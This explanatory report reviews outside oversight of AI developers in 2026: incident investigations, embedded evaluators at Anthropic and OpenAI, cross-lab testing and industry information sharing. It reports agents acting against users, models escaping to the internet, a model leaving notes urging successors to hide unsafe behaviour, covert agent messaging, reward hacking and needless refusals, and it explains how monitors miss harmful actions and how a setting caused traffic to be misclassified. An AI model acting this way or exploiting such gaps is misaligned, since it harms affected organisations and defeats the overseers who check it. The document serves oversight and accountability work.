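| Identify the models, the conditions and the agents' reasoning | Covered for 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Look for deception and collusion between agents | Covered for the same period |
| Find out whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Outside the scope |
| Trace the behaviour to training and assess the remedies | Outside the scope |
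| Run all the models involved | Sol only |
| Obtain complete transcripts | Nearly complete for the main message board by the third visit |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Not among the data OpenAI supplied |

For an even more thorough investigation, METR suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and accepted that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was narrower, and by that standard it went well, since the public had a detailed account about six weeks after the attack.

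The scope also excluded the question of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR already had reason to ask this, because its *Frontier Risk Report* had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms while taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, and suggested that the law should require this after severe incidents.

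The investigators' own account partly supports the critic. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry. But no such investigator existed in July, and OpenAI did supply evidence that weakened its own first account of the agents' motives.

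### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic also had incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. When it disclosed the first three, Anthropic had managed to contact two affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find all four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

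In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. It also said it planned to work with METR on an independent review.

The agreement followed in September. It lets METR read transcripts from outside the incident period and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. Anthropic calls the access "wide-ranging", and it looks better in two ways than what METR first had at OpenAI. METR has weeks instead of days, and it can look beyond the incidents for signs of a pattern, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do.

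METR does not appear to have published any findings yet. The eight weeks ended by 25 November if they ran from the date of signing and the two sides did not extend them. METR's list of publications on 23 November contained no report on the incidents, but this is weak evidence because the list also omitted the Hugging Face investigation. METR's 5 November report on the pace of Anthropic's research is separate, as The Indian Express points out. The public explanation of why Claude acted as it did has so far come from Anthropic itself.

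## On what terms do evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI?

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack could work at OpenAI only as long as the company invited them. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much more.

### The September promises

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the industry to pace the development of frontier AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. He thought they were key to verifying that companies follow their stated safety practices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators.

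Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 12 September. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

"Employee-like" access could mean many things, because a safety researcher and a salesperson at the same company see very different material. Charnock, who also led the work on the three Access Levels, sensibly proposes with colleagues that evaluators get access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers.

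### Seven questions for any arrangement

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle. They also discuss three drawbacks for the developer: leaks of trade secrets, damage to its reputation or legal position, and demands on staff time. Each of their recommendations has at least one of these drawbacks.

| Question | Recommendation | Likely cost to the developer |
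|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the controls and permissions that restrain those agents, and model alignment | Outsiders may find that safeguards work less well than the company has claimed |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with the same access as comparable employees; the developer explains any refusal | Evaluators may learn trade secrets, some of them by accident |
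| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Engineers, lawyers, security staff and managers have to support them throughout |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Extra demands on staff, often when they are busiest |
| What terms apply? | Both sides agree in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection | Negotiating time, and less freedom to refuse access later |
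| What does the public learn? | Evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter | Bad publicity and possible legal trouble |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body | Managers must respond, and the company must publish its plans |

The three recommended subjects all depend on details that outsiders rarely see. During a short exercise at Anthropic in March 2026, a METR staff member found that changing one setting made the company's systems misclassify an agent's traffic, so Anthropic's monitors would be much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

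A harmful action can escape monitoring because the monitors don't cover it, because they don't flag it, or because nobody reviews the flag in time. If monitors cover 99% of harmful actions and flag 80% of those, and reviewers respond in time to 90% of the flags, the company catches about 71% of harmful actions (0.99 × 0.8 × 0.9). Publishing only the 99% figure would make its monitoring look much better than it is.

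Those numbers are invented, but the problem is real. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its system. An embedded evaluator could run harmful-looking activity through the whole process and see what happens to it.

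Evaluators could test the controls on agents in a similar way, by telling a capable model to try to escape from the company's real sandbox (an isolated environment for running agents). Anthropic sandboxes only some of its internal agents, so evaluators could also ask whether the others have access too dangerous to allow without a sandbox.

Working inside a company lets alignment evaluators study a model throughout its training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had based these rewards partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Someone with the training records could look for the error directly, whereas someone testing the finished model would have to infer it from behaviour.

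Companies keep changing their models, tools and monitors, so a single review of these systems soon goes out of date. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer evaluators to have a continuous presence. They accept repeated reviews of flexible length as an interim measure, but don't consider them equivalent.

They think developers can limit most of the drawbacks. For example, evaluators can work on company devices, have their notes checked before they leave, and agree to a cooling-off period before joining a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Under strong restrictions like these, an evaluator might take fewer secrets to a rival than an employee who can change jobs at once.

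The legal and reputational risks are harder to remove. A US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and a court could also demand an AI evaluator's records. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers will largely have to accept this risk. That seems right, since an assessment that could never embarrass the company would provide little assurance.

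Staff time may be a bigger problem for the evaluators than for the companies. Few organisations can do this work, and those that can may have to take people off research or pre-deployment testing.

### METR at Anthropic

The six people METR sent to Anthropic in October have employee-level access, which at least in name is what Amodei and Altman had described. Amodei had committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement, but it is unclear whether this one has an end date and how freely METR can choose its topics.

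METR's review of Claude's cybersecurity incidents and its investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work are separate projects. Ajeya Cotra, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, said METR had deep access for the second. Its publication date implies that this investigation began by about 20 August, well before the October team arrived, so it is not evidence of how well the October arrangement works.

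Some security specialists welcomed the arrangement. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that he hoped it would become standard among frontier developers. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, also wanted it to go ahead, but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades.

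He also expected METR's access to give six people more material than they could examine. With an employee's view of the company, they would have to read risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results while designing their own tests.

A team this small can find serious problems, as METR's single staff member did in three weeks in March, but Krell is right that it can't vouch for the whole company. Readers will need the October team to say clearly which parts of Anthropic it did not get to.

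### Four assessments at OpenAI

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had set out its own expectations on 22 September, listing four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

OpenAI announced the four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It also published accompanying protocols on matters such as on-site security, disputes, conversations with employees and cooling-off periods. According to ITPro, assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on the assessment.

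**Apollo Research** has the most detailed assignment. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them or their successors. Apollo calls this subversion. The worry has some basis, because OpenAI has reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

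Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had already argued that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence before it can safely continue:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red teaming find no tendency towards it.
- Models never attempted it during internal deployment.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

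No single claim would be enough. A model that recognises tests may pass all of them, so Apollo also needs to know how it behaved in real work. Records of that work may show no problems only because the model concealed its plans, so Apollo also has to check whether anyone could have detected its reasoning.

Apollo will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and examine relevant code, datasets and results from reinforcement learning. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but not simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo may suggest people.

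**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, METR will set its own priorities within that run. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. This freedom is considerable but covers only one training run, so METR would have no agreed way to study worse behaviour in a different run.

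METR had proposed a broader scope in October. Under that proposal, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), independent experimenters would ideally have the same codebase and infrastructure access as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

**Transluce** will spend six weeks, starting in early December, assessing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). An outside assessment is useful because OpenAI may rely on clean results from these tests when it argues that a model is safe. Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected evaluations, many transcripts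 and some of OpenAI's written safety arguments. It can also use some tests of its own. It may ask for more access, and will publicly report any requests OpenAI refuses and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and help OpenAI improve alignment. They will publish some findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its purpose is closer to lending expertise, which the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, than to holding the company to account.

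| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Unknown in detail | Subversion by models | Misalignment in one large training run | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Model internals during training |
| Team | Six people | Six people | Unknown | Size unknown; OpenAI approves members | Unknown |
| Information | Employee-level access | Selected models, code, data, monitoring and staff | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Selected models, tests, transcripts and documents | "Deep access"; details unknown |
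| Duration | Unknown | Four months | Unknown | Six weeks | Unknown |
| Timing | Began in October 2026 | Start date unknown | Unknown | Begins in early December 2026 | Unknown |
| Terms on scope | Unknown | Agreed claims, models and periods | METR sets priorities within the run | OpenAI decides on requests for more | Unknown |
| Disclosure | Details unknown | Two public reports | Details unknown | Public report on released models only | Some findings |
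| Escalation | Unknown | Details unknown | Details unknown | OpenAI executives, then a board committee | Details unknown |

None of the five arrangements is publicly known to meet all seven recommendations. Too many terms of METR's arrangement at Anthropic are unknown to tell whether it does. The Apollo and Transluce pilots fall short on duration because both have a fixed end.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

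Transluce says the access in its own pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. In late September, Apollo argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. In November, it accepted narrower terms and called the pilot an ambitious first step.

Critics object first to the narrow scope. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. She thinks evaluators need to talk to staff, who can tell them what they are missing.

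Under the rules for Apollo, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved as a contact approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Suppose an engineer without that approval knows that someone switched off a monitor during an important training run. To discuss it with Apollo, she would have to let her employer know that she was talking to the evaluators, and if she worried about her job, she might say nothing.

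This worry is sharper because, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with the outsiders on the Hugging Face investigation. They were ostensibly fired for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration, and Mowshowitz leaves open whether that was justified. All three regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three have a personal dispute with OpenAI, but they also know what an employee there can see.

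Critics also complain that the pilots are short, though this is a weaker objection to Apollo's pilot than to Transluce's. If Apollo's six evaluators work full time for four months, they will put in more than 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Transluce has six weeks, which is enough time to discover that it needs more data, but perhaps not to obtain and study it. The Hugging Face investigators had to ask for a fuller set of transcripts after starting work.

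Mowshowitz's more fundamental criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such checking was Amodei's main reason for wanting embedded evaluators. For example, OpenAI says it requires isolation for programs that run untrusted code. Apollo or METR might come across a violation, but neither has the job of looking for one. It is unclear whether METR's team at Anthropic has that job.

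Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each different terms. Its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but the published terms support much of its description.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, and that its protocols balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the work. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Its spokesperson also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

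Security is a good reason for some of the limits. METR's two near-misses in 2026 show that evaluators can lose control of valuable information, and working on site on OpenAI's own devices reduces that risk. But security is a poor reason to stop evaluators who use those devices from reading relevant staff discussions. Confidentiality explains that restriction better. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may tell on-site evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management. Such disclosures are a risk for the developer, but they are also one of the main benefits of on-site evaluation for everyone else.

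The lack of settled norms explains why the four agreements differ, but not why they offer less than Altman promised. Anthropic had given METR employee-level access a month earlier despite the same lack of norms. OpenAI also had proposals to draw on. The AI Evaluator Forum had published minimum conditions for credible assessments, and Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators without enough access, resources or influence "may not amount to much".

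OpenAI links the pilots to the White House accord, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the pilots satisfy the accord. Even if they do, they may fall well short of Altman's pledge of 12 September, which Mowshowitz notes OpenAI did not mention when it cited the accord.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step towards broader ones.

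### Plans for 2027 and other companies

OpenAI and Transluce plan to start a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. Transluce would get more models and deeper access to the alignment tests. It would also learn how test results influence OpenAI's decisions to release models, so it could examine whether a bad result has any consequences. OpenAI and Transluce have not settled the details.

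METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the company's monitors but still have to agree on its scope. OpenAI intends it to be broader than the exercise METR published in October. The assessment could answer part of Mowshowitz's criticism if METR is allowed to compare the monitoring OpenAI has promised with the monitoring it actually runs. OpenAI says it will also arrange further embedded assessments in the longer term.

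Other developers have reason to consider the same step. In August 2026 NPR reported that a misconfigured test had let one of Meta's models reach the internet and compromise another company's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for embedded assessments. That support does not commit either company to a start date, a named evaluator or a level of access.

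## What do rival AI companies tell one another about safety?

Apart from a model's own developer, the people who know most about how such models fail work for its competitors. They build similar systems, run into similar problems and have their own tools for finding them. But Anthropic's Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that companies do a significant share of all alignment testing internally and publish the results late or never, which can create blind spots.

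Having rivals review each other's models also creates problems. The reviewing company may win customers if its competitor's model looks unsafe. It may not want to share its best tests, since these reveal what it worries about in its own models. A deal between two market leaders also raises competition law questions that a deal between a developer and METR mostly doesn't.

### The 2025 exchange

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both ran the same tests on their own models for comparison. They used public APIs, but each company relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside its models. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and a customer using ChatGPT might have seen different behavior.

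Anthropic's most labour-intensive test used a Claude-based agent to play the user in more than a thousand long conversations. Claude also scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. OpenAI (2025) relied more on fixed prompts and staged tasks. The companies exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August.

| Subject | Tester | Main result | Complication |
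|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious | The models had instructions that encouraged them to comply |
| Sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) | Anthropic | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree; Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage apparent delusions | The users were simulated |
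| Needless refusals | Anthropic | About 4% of transcripts for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 | The scenarios were extreme |
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | OpenAI | The Claude models refused as many as 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer and made more errors | The models could not look anything up |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI put most of the gap down to mistakes by its automatic grader |
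| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, with almost no difference between the companies | There were only 13 scenarios, mostly designed to trip up OpenAI's smaller models |

All six models are now several generations old, so these scores are history. The problems of interpretation are still relevant.

When companies compare their models on hallucination, whoever sets the penalty for wrong answers can decide which company comes out ahead. OpenAI described Claude's refusals as limiting its usefulness, although it also considers a refusal better than a wrong answer. On one set of short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In an invented example where that ratio is one to one, Claude answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while o3 answers 96 and gets 48 right and 48 wrong. If a right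 answer earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, o3 wins by 24 to 7.5. If a wrong answer loses two points, Claude wins by −15 to −48.

Neither company seems to have used this freedom to embarrass the other. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models overall. OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best of those tested at following a system's instructions when a user tried to override them. OpenAI had found the prompts for that test by attacking its own models, which probably gave Claude an advantage.

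Anthropic's unfamiliarity with OpenAI's models was a bigger problem than bias. Anthropic ran many of its tests in simple text-only software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. In a separate test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of this difference to its own set-up, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. Without that explanation, a reader might have concluded that OpenAI's models were safer, when the set-up may just have limited their performance.

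The two companies also had different access to each other's models. Anthropic could not use any test that required seeing a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI could read Claude's and published extracts from it. OpenAI found Opus 4's reasoning harder to interpret than o3's, in which plans to lie were often explicit. Both companies warned against precise comparisons between their models.

The exercise came late as a check on either company because the models were already on sale. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Opus 4.1. Each company said its newer model had improved on some of the weaknesses its rival had found, but readers had no way to verify this.

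### Was there a second round?

Anthropic called the exercise a good precedent but expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of its testing, because it takes a lot of organising and expertise in unfamiliar models. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement for another round. Under the proposed terms, each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and would keep none of the other's data (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*).

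It was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had concluded the deal before the Hugging Face attack in July, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean summary of the report. Both companies declined to comment. As of late September 2026, no repeat had been publicly confirmed.

Even a signed deal would not have covered the unreleased research model that carried out most of that month's attack. SBS also reports that Elon Musk suggested rival labs should review each other's models before release. That would be more useful than testing models already on sale, but labs would have to show competitors their next products.

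### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Rival AI companies can share warnings without sharing their models. In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share such warnings. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), listed the same six companies in testimony in June 2026, so xAI and Chinese developers were not members.

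The agreement covers three categories of information:

- *Vulnerabilities*, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison a model's training data.
- *Threats*, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including information about who might be responsible.
- *Capabilities of concern*, such as an ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

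Only member firms receive information shared under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations or preparing for incidents.

If a developer noticed its agents exchanging messages through a shared package store, as OpenAI's agents had before the Hugging Face attack, this would plausibly count as a capability of concern. The developer could send a short message through the Forum, and five other companies could check their own package stores that day, whereas a published report might take weeks. It is unclear whether any company has used the channel for a warning like this.

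The public learns very little about the safety information that rival AI companies share. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Frontier Model Forum, lists "jailbreak repositories", security vulnerabilities and safety protocols among the things members have shared. It reports that these supported improvements at the companies but doesn't describe any of the improvements. There is good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but less reason to withhold how many warnings members have sent or how many led to a fix, since publishing those numbers wouldn't help an attacker.

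The full agreement isn't public either, as a commenter points out in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The commenter also sees an advantage in private channels, because a company's lawyers may let researchers show rivals something the lawyers would never let them publish.

The best-documented use of the channel in 2026 was to detect copying. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect *adversarial distillation*, in which someone trains a cheaper imitation on a model's answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Detecting these imitations could improve safety,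 since they may lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects revenue. US officials reportedly estimate that such copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. The example shows that rivals will cooperate when doing so serves both safety and revenue, but it is little evidence of whether a company would warn the others about something that made its own model look bad.

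### Sharing methods but not results

Companies can also share tests without sharing their scores. The Forum has used its agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack, along with datasets for evaluating those answers. If a member runs such a dataset on its own model and finds that the answers reveal too much, it can retrain the model without telling the other members the original score.

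This arrangement avoids much of the commercial difficulty and spreads good practice to companies that would have designed a worse test. Anthropic thinks openly releasing test materials may scale better than joint exercises. Alongside its exchange with OpenAI, it was preparing to release several of its own, including the sabotage test SHADE-Arena. Once these are released, anyone can run them on any public model. Anthropic also describes a study that needed no agreement between the four developers whose models it compared. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, used more than 300,000 scenarios to compare how the models choose between conflicting principles.

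But if six companies rely on the same dataset, they will all miss whatever it leaves out. A good guide also has to cover the practical set-up, or a company may repeat Anthropic's trouble with tool use and mistake a model's clumsiness with tools for safety. OpenAI said that more standardised testing software would have made the 2025 exercise easier, and thought independent evaluators such as the British and American government institutes were particularly valuable here.

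The missing test results are the main problem for accountability. A developer can truthfully say that it follows an industry guide on testing for biological risks, and outsiders will still not know how its model performed.

### Should the industry write the rules?

The Forum also publishes guidance on outside assessment, which it divides into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum's members fund it and are the companies that outsiders would assess, so one objection is that they will favour rules they already meet or can easily meet.

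The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a briefing paper from May, gives some support for this. Three of its recommendations would make reporting rules less demanding for the Forum's members. The Forum wants narrow definitions of the incidents that companies must report to governments, written with input from those companies, and deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. It also recommends that telling other companies about a problem should not accidentally create a duty to tell a regulator.

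The Forum replies that broad definitions would bury serious incidents under trivial reports, that hasty reports are often wrong, and that companies would share fewer near-misses with competitors if doing so could lead to a penalty. The last argument is fairly persuasive for near-misses but much weaker for an event like the Hugging Face attack, where an outside company suffered the harm and had a strong interest in knowing quickly who was responsible. A first notice within a day or two, with a full analysis later, would deal with most of the concern about accuracy.

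The objection became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes the body as self-regulatory and modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees US brokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, but it answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three AI companies planned to go ahead "without government oversight" and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

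*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies first wanted federal oversight. Sam Altman also said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but saw no need to wait for one. Starting early is reasonable, because a government would need technical standards anyway and few people outside the companies could draft them. Their expertise is a good reason to let them help design a test, but it doesn't justify letting them decide what happens to a company that fails it.

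### Agreeing to slow down

US competition law bars agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Price fixing is the familiar example, but companies also compete on quality and on how soon they release better products. Companies can tell each other about a jailbreak and remain free to build and sell what they like, but they give up some of that freedom if they agree to train their next models more slowly.

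The Forum's agreement covers information close to the jailbreak end of this range. Specialists and lawyers from its members spent about a year defining what they could share and setting up legal protections, and the Forum says it designed the agreement partly to comply with antitrust law. The limits on how recipients may use the information probably help, since they make it harder to use a safety warning as commercial intelligence.

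Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal to pace the frontier went much further, and he acknowledged the legal difficulty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he wanted the US government to mediate discussions between the companies "or at least enable" them. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption.

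A waiver that let companies exchange evidence of danger would add some legal certainty to what the Forum's members already do. Coordinated pacing would need a broader waiver, because companies would have to discuss how fast each of them is moving, which is among their most commercially sensitive information, and perhaps agree on a limit.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Much of their case rests on the public support that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they also cite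 a July statement in which leading labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement, since praising an essay is not the same as agreeing to a speed limit. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because cautious lawyers may now advise against conversations that are legal.

The plaintiffs accept that safety may require AI development to slow, but their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies govern its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Regulation could also bind developers that never joined the agreement. Tom's Hardware reports that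 the Trump administration rejected Amodei's idea.

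## What can academics and think tanks learn without a company's invitation?

Most academics and think tanks don't have permission to test a company's unreleased models. They can test its public products like any other customer, apply to its researcher access programme, or study what it publishes and send it questions.

### Testing what anyone can buy

Anyone with an account can put thousands of questions to a public model and publish the scores. HELM Safety, a benchmark from Stanford, combines five tests of this kind, covering risks such as jailbreaks and social discrimination. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, runs a Frontier Hazard Tracker that compares how models behave as agents. In its 25 scenarios on reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.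 With one run per scenario, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 4%, so Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario many times. Repeated runs still cover only 25 scenarios, so a gap of two or three percentage points between leading models may not be informative, though a gap of 62 points is.

Readers can check public scores themselves, sometimes with only a calculator. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reprints HELM Safety results from the end of May, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro has 0.00 on the social discrimination test and an average of 0.87. Its five published scores average 0.70, and they average 0.87 only without the zero. The social discrimination test counts only exact matches with the right answer, so Gemini probably replied in a format the scoring software didn't recognise.

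Uninvited researchers can examine a model much more thoroughly if its weights are public. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their frontier models, so a university with enough computing power can fine-tune them or study their activations without asking. These companies also invite the least outside scrutiny. All three got an F for risk assessment in the index, and none reported outside testing before release.

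Outsiders have to wait for access to closed models. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, and launched it publicly on 9 July. Access can also end suddenly. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, which would have interrupted any study under way.

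### What access programmes offer

Testing a model thoroughly can cost more than a university department can afford. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer researchers free API credits, and several developers run *bug bounties*, which pay people for finding flaws. The credit programme details below come from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* and date from December 2025, while the bounty details come from the Future of Life Institute and date from mid-2026.

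| Programme | What it offers | Who can take part | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | API credits for a project; duration not disclosed | Applicants OpenAI accepts; it decides on any renewal | Rules not disclosed; the usage policy applies |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | API credits for a safety research project | Applicants Anthropic accepts; they must reapply for more | Rules not disclosed; the usage policy applies |
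| OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 (April to June 2026) | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all five questions | People OpenAI invited or whose applications it accepted | A non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, answers and findings |
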